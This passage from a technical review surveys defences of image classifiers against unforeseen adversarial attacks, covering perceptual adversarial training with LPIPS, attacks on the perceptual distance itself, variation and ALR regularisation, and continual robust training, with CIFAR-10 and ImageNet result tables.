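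To check LPIPS against human judgement, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people about 2,800 pairs of original and attacked images, each image for one second, and asked whether the two were the same. Across attacks, the share of "different" answers correlated at 0.94 with the LPIPS distance computed from an ordinary AlexNet. Even the distance computed from an untrained network matched people's answers better than ℓ2 did.

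### Attacks within an LPIPS limit

PGD needs a steepest step and a projection, and neither is simple for a distance computed by a network. A small change δ in the input changes φ by about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of φ. If g is the gradient of the loss, the best step of LPIPS size η maximises g·δ subject to ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η, and its direction is (JᵀJ)⁻¹g.

Suppose an image has two values, g is (2, 1), and φ is twice as sensitive to the first value as to the second. An ℓ2 step changes the first value more. The best LPIPS step has direction (0.5, 1), because changing the second value uses less of the allowed distance. It raises the loss 17% more than an ℓ2 step of the same LPIPS size. For real images JᵀJ is too large to invert, so the perceptual version of PGD approximates the step with five iterations of a standard method.

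A stronger attack, LPA (Lagrangian perceptual attack), replaces the limit with a penalty. It maximises

loss(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x′, x) − ε),

starting with λ = 0.01 and multiplying λ by ten whenever the result lies outside the limit. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses a faster version that raises λ from 1 to 10 within one run and skips the final projection, so some training examples may exceed the limit. The LPIPS distance can come from a fixed network, such as AlexNet, or from the classifier itself. In the second case, the perturbation set changes as the classifier learns.

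### Results of perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them against four attacks: ℓ∞ with a radius of 8/255, ℓ2 with a radius of 1, and StAdv and ReColorAdv at their original limits. They used all four attacks to train the MAX network and none of them to train the PAT networks. Union accuracy covers the four attacks, and the last column gives accuracy under LPA at an LPIPS radius of 0.5.

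| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| MAX | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| PAT, distance from the classifier | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| PAT, distance from AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

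PAT matched or beat MAX on union accuracy in about a quarter of the training time. Under StAdv attacks, the AlexNet version was more accurate than a network trained on StAdv alone, which reached 53.9%. However, its clean accuracy was 15 points lower than that of the ℓ∞-trained network, and both PAT versions were about 20 points less accurate than that network under ℓ∞ attacks. On 100 ImageNet classes, with JPEG as a fifth attack, the best PAT network reached 32.5% union accuracy, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training and 0.5% for ℓ∞ training.

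It is debatable whether these attacks were really unseen. LPA succeeded on nearly all the images on which the ℓ2 attack or StAdv succeeded, and Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that this explains PAT's success. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal point out in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) that the LPIPS set contains a large part of the other sets. The results are therefore better evidence for training on a broad, well-chosen set of perturbations than for robustness to perturbations outside that set. Text classifiers have a similar limit. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), training a spam filter on inserted characters protected it almost fully against related edits, but much less against other kinds of attack.

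PAT also leaves networks vulnerable to many perturbations within the set it trains on. The AlexNet version was trained at an LPIPS radius of 1, yet LPA at half that radius reduced its accuracy to 9.8%. On the ImageNet classes, no network kept more than 2.4% accuracy under LPA. The fast attack used in training may miss many of the perturbations that the slower LPA finds.

### Attacks on the distance itself

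LPIPS uses a neural network to measure distance, so an attacker can target the distance as well as the classifier. Training can then exclude an invisible change because its LPIPS distance is large, or include an obvious change, which may alter what the image shows, because its distance is small. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) raised this problem for Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and *R-LPIPS* (2023) showed that LPIPS is vulnerable to adversarial examples.

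*R-LPIPS* applied adversarial training to the distance, adjusting how it weights each layer's responses but not the underlying AlexNet. The new distance was more robust to ℓ∞ and ℓ2 PGD, but its robustness is not guaranteed, and the paper leaves training classifiers with it to future work. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) found that newer distances based on several vision transformers are vulnerable too. They built a distance from a network whose output never changes by more than its input does, which gives a certificate for every change within an ℓ2 ball. This brings back an ℓ2 limit, but only to protect the distance, not to define which changes people can see.

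### Variation regularisation

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal kept the usual training attacks and limited how far the network's outputs can move. They assume that the developer trains on a perturbation set S and that the attacker uses a larger set T that contains S. For a network h that outputs logits, they define its variation over a set N as

V(h, N) = E [ max_{x₁,x₂∈N(x)} ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ].

This is the largest distance between the logits for any two allowed versions of an image, averaged over images. If the loss changes by at most M₁ per unit of change in the logits, then

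L_T − L_S ≤ M₁ · V(h, T),

where L_T and L_S are the average worst losses over the two sets. The proof is short. The worst change in S also belongs to T, so its logits lie within the maximum distance of those for the worst change in T.

A developer who does not know T cannot measure V(h, T). The argument therefore requires an expansion function s that starts at zero, rises steadily and satisfies V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every network considered. For a linear model, doubling an ℓ2 radius doubles the variation, so s(v) = 2v. If S contains only the unaltered image, V(h, S) is zero for every network and no such function exists in general.

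Dai and colleagues (2022) proved that a linear expansion function exists between ℓp balls for linear models whose weights are not too uneven across directions. For deep networks they have only measurements. Across 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 for each of two training attacks, variation over the larger ℓ∞ and ℓ2 sets stayed below a straight line with a fairly small slope. They acknowledge that the bound can be loose and that an expansion function may not exist for neural networks.

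Variation regularisation adds λ times the variation over S to the adversarial training loss. In the CIFAR-10 results below, the attacker could use the perturbation set used in training, ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 12/255, ℓ2 perturbations of radius 1, StAdv or ReColorAdv. The StAdv column counts an image only if the model also classifies it correctly under the training attack.

| Network and training attack | Penalty | Clean | Training attack | StAdv | Union |
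|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ℓ2 0.5 | No | 88.49% | 66.65% | 0.76% | 0.33% |
| | Yes | 85.21% | 67.38% | 34.40% | 11.77% |
| ResNet-18, ℓ∞ 8/255 | No | 82.83% | 47.47% | 4.38% | 2.48% |
| | Yes | 72.91% | 48.84% | 18.62% | 12.59% |
| WideResNet-28-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | No | 85.93% | 49.86% | 2.28% | 1.10% |
| | Yes | 72.73% | 49.94% | 25.33% | 14.72% |

The penalty preserved accuracy under the training attack and greatly improved it under StAdv. Clean accuracy fell by about 3 points for the ℓ2-trained network and by 10 to 13 points for the ℓ∞-trained ones.

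The penalty works well with PAT. At an LPIPS radius of 0.5, it raised union accuracy over Laidlaw and colleagues' four attacks from 2.1% to 24.9%, and accuracy under LPA from 2.2% to 29.7%. Clean accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%. Plain PAT at a radius of 1 has only slightly higher union accuracy, and its clean accuracy is 13.5 points lower. But much of the gain in union accuracy came from higher accuracy under StAdv, and accuracy under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks fell by about 7 points each.

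### ALR and its bound

A simpler penalty came from Dai and colleagues (2025). Adversarial ℓ2 regularisation (ALR) compares the logits for an altered image with those for the original:

R = (1/m) Σᵢ max_{x′∈C(xᵢ)} ‖h(x′) − h(xᵢ)‖₂,

where C is the training attack's perturbation set and m is the number of images. By the triangle inequality, variation regularisation's penalty is between one and two times this one. ALR also resembles TRADES, but it measures Euclidean distance between logits instead of divergence between probabilities.

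Theorem 3.1 of the paper relates the losses L₁ and L₂ under two attacks with perturbation sets C₁ and C₂, where L₁ is the larger loss. It assumes that the loss lies between 0 and M₂ and changes by at most M₁ per unit of change in the logits. For n independently drawn images, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

L₁ − L₂ ≤ (M₁/n) Σᵢ [ max_{x′∈C₁(xᵢ)} ‖h(x′) − h(xᵢ)‖₂ + max_{x′∈C₂(xᵢ)} ‖h(x′) − h(xᵢ)‖₂ ] + D,

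with D = M₂ √(log(2/ρ) / (2n)).

In words, the gap between the losses is at most M₁ times the sum of the network's average sensitivities to the two attacks, plus a sampling error D. If one attack moves an image's logits by at most 1 and the other by at most 6, the two attacked versions are at most 7 apart. (D should be twice as large, because the difference between two losses can range from −M₂ to M₂, but it still shrinks as n grows.)

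Unlike the earlier bound, this one does not require either set to contain the other. But it includes the sensitivity to the unseen attack, which training does not control. In the example, halving the sensitivity to the training attack lowers the sum only from 7 to 6.5. ALR may also reduce the sensitivity to the unseen attack, but the theorem does not imply this, so it needs to be tested. A small gap is also not enough for robustness, because a network that gives the same logits for every image has no sensitivity to any attack but cannot tell classes apart.

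On CIFAR-10, ALR did reduce the harm from unseen attacks. Dai and colleagues (2025) trained WideResNet-28-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with and without ALR at λ = 1:

| Test | Without ALR | With ALR |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.17% | 89.43% |
| ℓ2 0.5 | 69.70% | 69.84% |
| StAdv | 2.08% | 48.23% |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.41% | 34.00% |
| ReColorAdv | 44.94% | 65.46% |
| Union of the four | 1.24% | 31.27% |

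They tested StAdv with only 20 gradient steps, and report no gradient-free version of the attack, so 48.23% may overstate the true accuracy.

### Twelve attacks and noise penalties

Dai and colleagues (2025) also compared penalties on the 12 attacks described earlier. Besides ALR and variation regularisation, they tried penalties that measure how far the logits move when random noise is added to an image. These take less computation because they don't require a search for a harmful change. The comparison used λ = 0.5 for ALR.

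| Training attack | Penalty | Clean | Training attack accuracy | StAdv | Average of 12 | Union of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | None | 91.08% | 70.02% | 0.79% | 44.25% | 0.10% |
| | Variation | 89.99% | 70.38% | 13.41% | 48.94% | 5.40% |
| | ALR | 89.57% | 70.29% | 17.44% | 48.92% | 5.94% |
| | Uniform noise | 88.34% | 66.66% | 26.22% | 49.16% | 6.23% |
| | Gaussian noise | 86.89% | 68.19% | 16.54% | 49.33% | 4.18% |
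| ℓ∞ | None | 85.53% | 50.98% | 6.34% | 48.66% | 1.31% |
| | Variation | 82.58% | 51.53% | 18.98% | 50.50% | 5.08% |
| | ALR | 83.18% | 51.47% | 19.50% | 50.02% | 5.52% |
| | Uniform noise | 78.04% | 40.59% | 42.25% | 51.63% | 8.36% |
| | Gaussian noise | 80.65% | 46.12% | 34.57% | 52.06% | 6.28% |

Every penalty raised union accuracy, but it stayed below the 10% that a classifier would get by always predicting the same class. StAdv accuracy with ALR was far lower than the 48.23% reported above, so that earlier result depends heavily on the strength of the penalty. Average accuracy rose by at most about five points, and the penalties slightly lowered accuracy under some attacks, such as glitch.

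A broader test, *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), covered 16 defended models and nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The defences had made progress on average accuracy, but every model did worse than random guessing in the worst case. The test includes very strong attacks, so it is harder than one that keeps to the usual limits on attack strength.

The noise penalties help in initial training but often hurt in fine-tuning, when a developer adapts an existing robust network to a new attack. In initial training, they lower accuracy somewhat under the training attack but raise it under others. Uniform noise lowered the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy by 10 points under ℓ∞ attacks and raised it by 36 under StAdv. After fine-tuning, the developer measures union accuracy over the old and new attacks. Both are now training attacks, so this measure includes the accuracy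 lost under them but not the accuracy gained under other attacks.

ALR avoids most of this loss because it searches for the perturbations allowed in training that move the logits furthest. Dai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned networks on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, for 144 pairs of initial and new attacks. Adding ALR only in fine-tuning raised union accuracy for most pairs, by up to 8.66 points, although it lowered clean accuracy. Uniform noise lowered union accuracy for many pairs.

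### Continual robust training

If no initial training covers every attack, a developer can update the model as people discover new ones. Dai and colleagues (2025) call this continual robust training. The developer first trains the model adversarially on the known attacks, then fine-tunes it briefly after each discovery. The goal is to keep the worst-case loss below one limit during a grace period after each discovery and below a lower limit afterwards, so the speed of the update and the model's initial resistance to the new attack both matter.

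Fine-tuning on the new attack alone makes the network lose robustness to earlier attacks. An ℓ2-trained network had 69.7% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, but only 45.45% after ten epochs of fine-tuning on StAdv. Fine-tuning it next on ℓ∞ attacks reduced its StAdv accuracy from 54.50% to 11.17%. One remedy is to continue training on the old attacks, which is called replay. The developer can always do this, because they still know how to generate those attacks.

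The next table shows results for CIFAR-10 networks that were first trained on ℓ2 attacks, with StAdv, ℓ∞ and ReColorAdv then introduced in that order. In this table, replay means choosing one attack per batch, as in E-AT, while MAX replays all the known attacks. The ALR rows include the penalty in initial training as well.

| Fine-tuning | ℓ2, after adding StAdv | StAdv, after adding StAdv | StAdv, at the end | Union of four, at the end |
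|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attack only | 45.45% | 54.50% | 3.93% | 2.49% |
| New attack only, with ALR | 62.22% | 61.50% | 25.77% | 19.20% |
| Replay | 57.88% | 54.27% | 44.81% | 29.44% |
| Replay, with ALR | 59.18% | 65.14% | 58.50% | 34.92% |
| MAX | 57.07% | 58.67% | 57.53% | 36.02% |

ALR slows forgetting but does not replace replay. Even with ALR, the network trained without replay lost more than half of its StAdv accuracy over the next two updates. Adding ALR to replay raised the final union accuracy by 5.5 points.

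Forgetting also occurs when the type of perturbation stays the same. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) trained on a sequence of PGD attacks that differed only in strength and number of steps, and its plain baseline lost much of its robustness to earlier attacks. Its remedy combines samples of earlier examples with a component that learns which part of the defence to use.

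### Updating compared with training from scratch

Dai and colleagues (2025) compared the updated network with networks trained on all four attacks from the start:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Average of four | Union | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, MAX | 84.30% | 54.18% | 37.44% | 61.09 |
| From scratch, AVG | 87.77% | 54.50% | 30.39% | 51.55 |
| From scratch, one random attack per batch | 86.32% | 54.27% | 30.76% | 13.15 |
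| Updates with replay and ALR | 87.62% | 58.85% | 34.92% | 26.86 |

The updated network has the highest average accuracy, but training from scratch with MAX gives the highest union accuracy. Training from scratch on random attacks took half the total time of updating, though that total depends on an initial ALR run that the paper lists at 17.17 hours in one table and 11.15 in another. The main advantage of updating is speed after a new attack is discovered, since the last update took 3.35 hours.

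ALR is not always the best use of the extra time. Updates with MAX and no ALR took 26.75 hours in total and reached a slightly higher union accuracy, 36.02%, though the last update alone took 8.45 hours. The choice of first attack mattered more. When the sequence began with ℓ∞ and ended with ℓ2, updates with MAX reached 41.48% union accuracy, higher than that of any network trained from scratch. In that order, adding ALR to replay raised union accuracy only from 37.23% to 38.24%.

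On ImageNette, adding ALR to replay raised final union accuracy from 36.31% to 42.62%, but training from scratch with MAX reached 55.31%. On CIFAR-100, ALR generally did not improve on ordinary fine-tuning. Hou and Liu review earlier attempts to defend one model against diverse attacks and likewise describe the gains from new training objectives as marginal.
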